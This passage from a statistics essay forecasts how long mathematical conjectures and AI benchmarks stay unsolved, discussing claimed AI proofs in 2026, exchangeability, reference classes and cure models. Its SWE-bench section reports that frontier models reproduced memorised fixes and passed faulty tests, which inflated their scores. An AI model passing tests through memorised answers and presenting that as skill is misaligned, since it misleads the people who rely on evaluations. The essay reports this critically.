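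A problem's age is also a poor measure of how much effort has gone into solving it. A question that Erdős asked once in an obscure paper may have gone 50 years without a serious attempt, while the unit distance conjecture had decades of expert attention. Human effort is now falling as machine effort rises. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

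### The claims of autumn 2026

The seven Millennium Prize Problems are a second fixed list, chosen in 2000 by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million for each. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture, or one problem in about 160 problem-years, a rate of about 0.006 solutions per problem per year. OpenAI began running its unreleased model on all six remaining problems on 1 September 2026. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents worked at once, for about 88 hours in total, and that the computation for the one success cost millions of dollars.

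That success concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question of whether a smooth flow can break down had been open for about 90 years. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. By early December, this and the later claims stood as follows.

| Claim | Date and source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes flows can break down under an outside force | 8 September, OpenAI | Lean proof published, but it does not match the paper |
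| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | 26 October, OpenAI | Proof released for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October, OpenAI | Proof released for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically | 26 October, OpenAI | A committee of five physicists is satisfied; the rest of the prize problem is open |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November, Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude | Lean specialists have certified it; no decision on the prize |
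| Navier–Stokes flows can break down without an outside force | 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | No outside check reported by 25 November |

The mismatch in the first Navier–Stokes proof is probably not fatal. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code proves the result by a different route from the paper, but Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. Credit is also disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models.

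The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, had been the standard example of a conjecture that stayed unsolved however much effort went into it. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that on 21 November two Lean organisations confirmed both Alpöge's proof, about 17 million lines long, and the statement it proves. Four days later, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) said that nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement, but the organisations' certificate covers that step. Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand parts of the argument.

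If the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results both stand, researchers solved two of six problems in less than a year. At a hazard of 0.01 a year for each problem, the chance of two or more solutions in that time was about one in 700. If only the Riemann result stands, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one solution, about one in 17, which is surprising but not extraordinary.

The Yang–Mills result suggests that a problem's age may be a poor guide to its difficulty. It builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. The other half of the same prize problem, known as the mass gap, is to prove that the theory has no massless particles. It is as old as the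 half that OpenAI claims to have solved, but Witten guesses that a proof is "pretty far off" because he knows of no comparable groundwork for it.

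## Whether past challenges form a sample

The two halves of the Yang–Mills prize problem are equally old but do not look equally hard. Using one half to forecast the other means assuming they are alike, and using any pooled rate means making the same assumption on a larger scale. For example, a rate of 0.01 solutions a year for famous conjectures helps forecast an open conjecture only if the conjectures in the record are a fair sample for it.

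### Exchangeable challenges

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this assumption exact. Cases are *exchangeable* if relabeling them in any way changes none of the probabilities a forecaster assigns to their outcomes. For example, a forecaster who knows nothing that distinguishes challenge A from challenge B must consider it equally likely that researchers will solve only A within ten years and that they will solve only B.

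Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that exchangeability describes the forecaster's information, not a physical property of the cases. In their example, someone draws balls from an urn like Laplace's and puts them back. That person will usually judge that the order of the draws carries no information, and exchangeability requires only that judgement.

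Exchangeable cases are usually not independent, so the outcome of one is evidence about the others. If they were independent, a record of past challenges would not help predict whether a new one will be solved. Suppose challenges A and B have the same unknown chance of being solved within ten years, and a forecaster considers every value of that chance equally likely. By Laplace's rule, if researchers solve A in that time, the forecaster's probability for B rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

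De Finetti proved that if an exchangeable sequence could go on indefinitely, its probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a distribution F from a prior and then drawn each case independently from F. As cases accumulate, their observed frequencies approach F. For challenges, F is the distribution of lifetimes, so a forecaster who accepts exchangeability can estimate an open challenge's prospects from the survival curve of the others.

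A weaker condition, *partial exchangeability*, assumes exchangeability only within groups. Fortini and Petrone describe hospitals that each record whether patients' tumours shrink. Patients in the same hospital are exchangeable. If all the hospitals give the same treatment, the hospitals are exchangeable too, because their names carry no information. If they give different doses, the hospitals are no longer exchangeable, and a sensible prior treats those with similar doses as similar. Board games, conjectures and language tests might be groups of this kind, each informative about its own members and somewhat informative about the others.

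### Twenty solved cases

Comparable cases can change a forecast a great deal. In the gamma mixture with a = 1 and b = 10 years, a forecaster who knows only a challenge's age gives it a median of 20 more years at age 10 and 60 more at age 50. Suppose the forecaster then finds a record of challenges with the same hazard rate, in which researchers solved 20 over 200 challenge-years. Each solution adds 1 to a and each year of observation adds 1 to b, so a = 21 and b = 210. The median remaining lifetime is then

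(210 + t)(2^(1/21) − 1),

or 7.4 years at age 10 and 8.7 at age 50.

| Record of comparable challenges | Median remaining lifetime at age 10 | At age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 60 years |
| 2 solved in 20 challenge-years | 10 years | 21 years |
| 20 solved in 200 | 7.4 years | 8.7 years |
| 200 solved in 2,000 | 7.0 years | 7.1 years |

All the records have the same rate as the prior, 0.1 a year, so the changes come entirely from the forecaster's growing certainty about that rate. When the record contains 200 years of observation, 40 more years of failure on one challenge have little effect on the forecast.

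This calculation assumes that every challenge has the same rate, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Exchangeable challenges can have different rates, as long as the forecaster can't tell in advance which have the high ones. The forecaster can then learn from a long record how widely the rates vary. If they follow a gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 10, the medians stay at 20 and 60 years however many cases the forecaster collects. Age still affects the forecast, but the forecaster now knows this from data instead of assuming it.

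A large record therefore settles how much age matters, and it may matter a lot. The record must include many old cases, because the survival curves for a common rate and for mixed rates differ most at great ages. Existing records are weakest at those ages, as shown by the four curves that fit the 144 conjectures equally well.

### One problem in four classes

Someone still has to decide which cases are comparable. For example, each of the 68 Erdős problems that Bloom selected in August 2026 belongs to several groups with estimated hazard rates, and each rate implies a different forecast if it stays constant.

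| Group that contains the problem | Solutions per open problem per year | Median remaining lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures | 0.01 | 69 years |
| Erdős problems, over their whole history | 0.011 | 63 years |
| Erdős problems, January 2024 to August 2025 | 0.17 | 4 years |
| Bloom's 68 problems, August to October 2026 | 1.4 | 6 months |

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one a forecaster chooses. The traditional advice, from Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that might be the last row of the table, but its 17 solutions all came within 75 days, and many came from one model. A forecaster who wants more reliable statistics has to use the higher rows, where most of the data come from years before machines could contribute.

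Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects other theories of probability as well as frequentism, which defines probability as frequency within a class. Many philosophers have treated it as a defect of frequentism alone. Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. In his view, the versions of these theories that avoid the problem place so few constraints on probabilities that they no longer guide decisions.

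Hájek separates two questions: what the true probability is, and which probability to act on. He thinks the first goes away if we treat every probability as conditional. The Erdős problem then has one chance of lasting ten more years given that it is a famous conjecture, another given that it is one of Bloom's 68, and so on, but no single unconditional chance. He concedes that the second question remains. A forecaster who calls a set of cases exchangeable has already answered it, by accepting that none of the labels within the set matter.

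The calendar-year label clearly does matter. The hazard rate on Bloom's list rose more than a hundredfold in late 2026, so a conjecture that people solved in 1950 is not exchangeable with one that the models of 2026 can attempt. One could try to keep the older cases by measuring lifetimes in cumulative effort instead of years, but the effort rule did not fit the longer record of Erdős problems either.

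### The challenges that reach a list

Pooling cases reduces random error but not error from how people chose the cases. Lists of conjectures favour famous ones and perhaps recently solved ones. Suppose 120 of the 200 challenge-years in the earlier record came from solved challenges and 80 from open ones, and the compiler had found every solved challenge but only half of the open ones. The full record would be 280 challenge-years, and the median remaining lifetime at age 10 would be 10.1 years, not 7.4. With ten times as many cases and the same omissions, the forecaster would get 7.0 years when the right answer was 9.7. The error would still be 2.7 years, but the forecaster would be much more confident.

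Lists of benchmarks also miss finished cases, which drop out when developers stop reporting scores on them. Akhtar and colleagues' leaderboard requirement excluded BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. An analyst who sees only the surviving list can't tell how many missing benchmarks had been mastered and how many had never attracted much interest. The remedy is to choose the list before the outcomes are known, as Bloom did.

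### Two disputes over success

Cases can be pooled only if "solved" means the same thing for all of them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is an example of a test that stopped measuring what its designers intended. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project, and a model solves it if its change to the code passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems.

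In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In about 49 of these, the tests rejected correct solutions over details that the problem description never mentioned. For instance, one test failed any solution that didn't contain a function called "get_annotation". In about 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

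Those 82 problems are 16% of the set, so a model working only from the descriptions might never score much above 84%. The best score in February was 80.9%. SWE-bench Verified could therefore stay open indefinitely under the 90% rule from the benchmark life table, even if a model programmed perfectly.

A model can pass the faulty tests if its training data included the answers. The problems are public, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled which software version had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. A score of 90% would so have been better evidence of memorised answers than of programming skill.

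It is unclear whether to record such a benchmark as ended after 18 months, since its makers retired it, or as still open, since no model had passed 90%. Adding it to the eight benchmarks in the life table would make the mean lifetime 33 months in the first case and 39 in the second. The difference is modest because the doubt here concerns one benchmark in nine, but it could apply to others too.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks and that engineers identified 249. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it retracts the recommendation. If that is right, sound tasks can account for at most about 70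 points of the 80.3% score, and at least about 10 points must come from broken tasks. Some faults raise scores, because the tests are lax enough to pass incomplete solutions, while others lower them.

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about what counts as the machine. The benchmark, released in March 2026, places a model in unfamiliar puzzle games and scores how efficiently it learns to win them. The software that connects a model to the games, its *harness*, determines how much the model can remember from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on the same day with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $19,000 compared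 with $26,000.

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off in the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also notes that many outlets, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without saying that the older model had used the Standard harness.

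The argument had begun in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI raised Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3% by preserving its reasoning and condensing old context. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings are fair if they are open to all of a provider's customers, but that a harness must not be built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is more critical and describes the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers cannot use.

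Chollet's rule seems reasonable for judging what a company's product can do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from either harness, so the analyst has to choose between them. Under the 90% rule, ARC-AGI-3 either ended after about five months or is still open at 62.7%, depending on the harness. The analyst then has to apply the same harness rule to every other benchmark in the record, including those whose leaderboards never stated what harness a model used.

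### Thirty solutions that count as nine

In de Finetti's model, the cases are independent once we know the distribution F that they come from. AI challenges often break this condition, because one model or one idea can solve several at once. Suppose researchers have solved 30 challenges in groups of five, and the outcomes of two challenges in the same group have a correlation of 0.6. Correlation multiplies the variance of an average by

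1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 30 cases carry as much information as 30/3.4, or about nine, independent ones. If the correlation were zero they would count as 30, and if it were 1 they would count as six.

The same discount weakens the benefit of pooling. Twenty solutions over 200 challenge-years, in groups of five with a correlation of 0.6, are worth roughly 5.9 solutions over 59 years. The median remaining lifetime is then 8.4 years at age 10 and 12.6 years at age 50, compared with 7.4 and 8.7 for independent cases, so age regains some of its influence. (Shrinking the record in proportion is only an approximation.)

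Enlarging a group adds little information. At a correlation of 0.6, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent cases. If OpenAI's entire October 2026 release counts as one group, it provides fewer than two independent cases for estimating how long open problems last.

The value of 0.6 is illustrative, not measured. The shared factor that Krakauer found in models' benchmark scores suggests a high correlation, but it concerns differences between models, not the dates when challenges end. Estimating the correlation for solution dates would require a record with many groups, each tied to a particular model or method, and assigning cases to groups would take judgement.

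Correlation can also help with prediction. Suppose two challenges in the same group each have a 10% chance of being solved this year, and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.6. If a model solves one of them, the chance for the other rises to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 64%. Whether a closely related problem was solved last month can therefore be far better evidence about a challenge's prospects than how long both problems have been open.

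### Challenges that nobody can solve

A sample of solved challenges can never include an impossible one. Statisticians handle a similar problem in medicine with *cure models*, which divide patients into those who will eventually relapse and those whom the treatment has cured. For challenges, the corresponding survival function is

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₁(t),

where π is the share that nobody will ever solve and S₁ is the survival function of the rest. Suppose 10% of the challenges on a list are impossible and researchers solve the others at a constant hazard of 5% a year.

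| Age of the open challenge | Chance that it is impossible | Median remaining lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10% | 16 years |
| 20 years | 23% | 21 years |
| 40 years | 45% | 48 years |
| 70 years | 79% | None |

Mixing alone gives the list a strong Lindy effect. From age 44, an open challenge is more likely than not to stay open forever, so it no longer has a median remaining lifetime. Ord generalises the Lindy effect to include cases where the chance of lasting forever rises with age.

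The 79% depends on knowing that solvable challenges are solved at a rate of 5% a year. Davidson found that allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible only slightly reduced his forecast. For example, one of his rules assumes one trial a year and a first-trial probability of 1/300. Under that rule, 64 years of failure would be likely even if AGI were possible, so they raise the probability that it is impossible only from 10% to 12%. At a hazard of 5% a year, the same 64 years would raise it to 73%.

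Estimating π from data is also difficult, because impossible challenges look very much like extremely hard ones. Suppose the 10% were not impossible but had a hazard of 0.5% a year. After 70 years, 9.8% of all challenges would still be open, compared with 12.7% if the 10% were impossible. On a list of 200 challenges, each followed for 70 years, that is about 20 open challenges compared with 25, and the count typically varies by four or five through chance alone. But a challenge still open at age 70 would have a 42% chance of being solved in the next 50 years if the 10% were extremely hard, and a 20% chance if they were impossible.

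Some evidence that a challenge is impossible comes from outside the record. Engineers read the tests in SWE-bench Verified and found why the faulty problems were impossible. A disproof of a conjecture counts as a solution, so the challenge is impossible only if neither a proof nor a disproof exists, or if any that exists is beyond anyone's reach. Every false conjecture, including the unit distance conjecture, would be an impossible challenge on a list that counted only proofs.

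### Grouping by features

A defender of pooling can accept all these differences and compare a challenge only with others that share its important features. Easy checking is a plausible feature, because a model can try many answers when a computer can test each one. Plentiful training data is another. Mathematical statements written in Lean would then be grouped with programming tasks that have reliable tests, but not with running a laboratory. FrontierMath Tier 4, whose answers a computer can check, fits the expectation that such challenges are solved quickly.

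Grouping makes exchangeability more believable, but the members of a group can still differ in difficulty. All 68 of Bloom's problems had Lean statements, which made solutions easy to check, but Astra's repeated attempts showed that the problems vary widely in difficulty. A forecaster can still treat the 68 as exchangeable before anyone tries them, but because their difficulty varies, each failed attempt at a problem is evidence that it is one of the harder ones.

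Splitting the cases by feature leaves fewer in each group. The relative standard error of a group's estimated hazard rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of solved cases in that group. The table starts with 30 solved cases and splits them evenly by features that each have two values. The last column applies the discount for correlation.

| Features used | Groups | Solved cases per group | Error if independent | Error if correlated |
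|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 | 18% | 34% |
| 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 37% | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 3.75 | 52% | 95% |

When past challenges are grouped by three features and their solutions are correlated, the error in each group's estimated rate is nearly as large as the rate itself. The grouping removes most of the unlike cases, but it leaves the forecaster very little data.

Akhtar and colleagues came close to grouping AI challenges in this way. They had 23 researchers label 60 benchmarks by properties such as language, answer format and whether the questions followed a template, but they compared saturation rather than completed lifetimes. Of the 60 benchmarks, 44 were English-only and 16 multilingual, while 14 used templates and 46 did not. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, the saturation rates of the English-only and multilingual groups would need to differ by nearly 30 percentage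 points to stand out from chance. Crossing four such two-way splits would create 16 groups averaging fewer than four benchmarks each.

Groups chosen by one feature may also differ in others. Akhtar and colleagues grouped benchmarks by language, authorship and answer format, but the groups also differed in age. Comparing them therefore partly compares old benchmarks with new ones, and correcting for age leaves even less data for each comparison.

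A hierarchical model reduces this problem by using data from all groups to estimate the rate in each one. Suppose records from many fields show that their hazard rates follow a gamma distribution with a = 4 and b = 40 years, for an average of 0.1 a year. In one field, researchers have solved two challenges in 40 challenge-years, a raw rate of 0.05. Combining this record with the distribution for all fields gives an estimate of (4 + 2)/(40 + 40), or 0.075. If the field had 20 solutions in 400 challenge-years, its raw rate would be the same, but the combined estimate would be 24/440, or 0.055, because the field's own record would carry more weight. Fortini and Petrone show that, under the assumed model, forecasts that use every group's data are on average at least as accurate as those based on one group alone.

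That method needs enough fields to show how much rates vary between them. Four or five would give only a rough idea, and the answer would depend heavily on the forecaster's prior. A simpler alternative, as in the dose example, is to measure a feature on a scale and assume that the hazard changes smoothly along it. The effort needed to check one answer could serve as the scale. This requires one extra number instead of a separate rate for every group, but it fails if the relationship is not smooth, for instance if checking matters only once a computer can do it without help.

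Hindsight can also influence the choice of features. By late 2026 it was well known that models had done well on problems with checkable answers, so a grouping by checkability was bound to fit the record. Searching through many features makes this worse. Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties, and if none of 14 independent properties had any effect, there would still be a 51% chance that at least one appeared significant at the 5% level. A fair test would be to label today's open challenges by how hard their answers are to check and how much data is available, then compare how many in each group are solved over the next few years.
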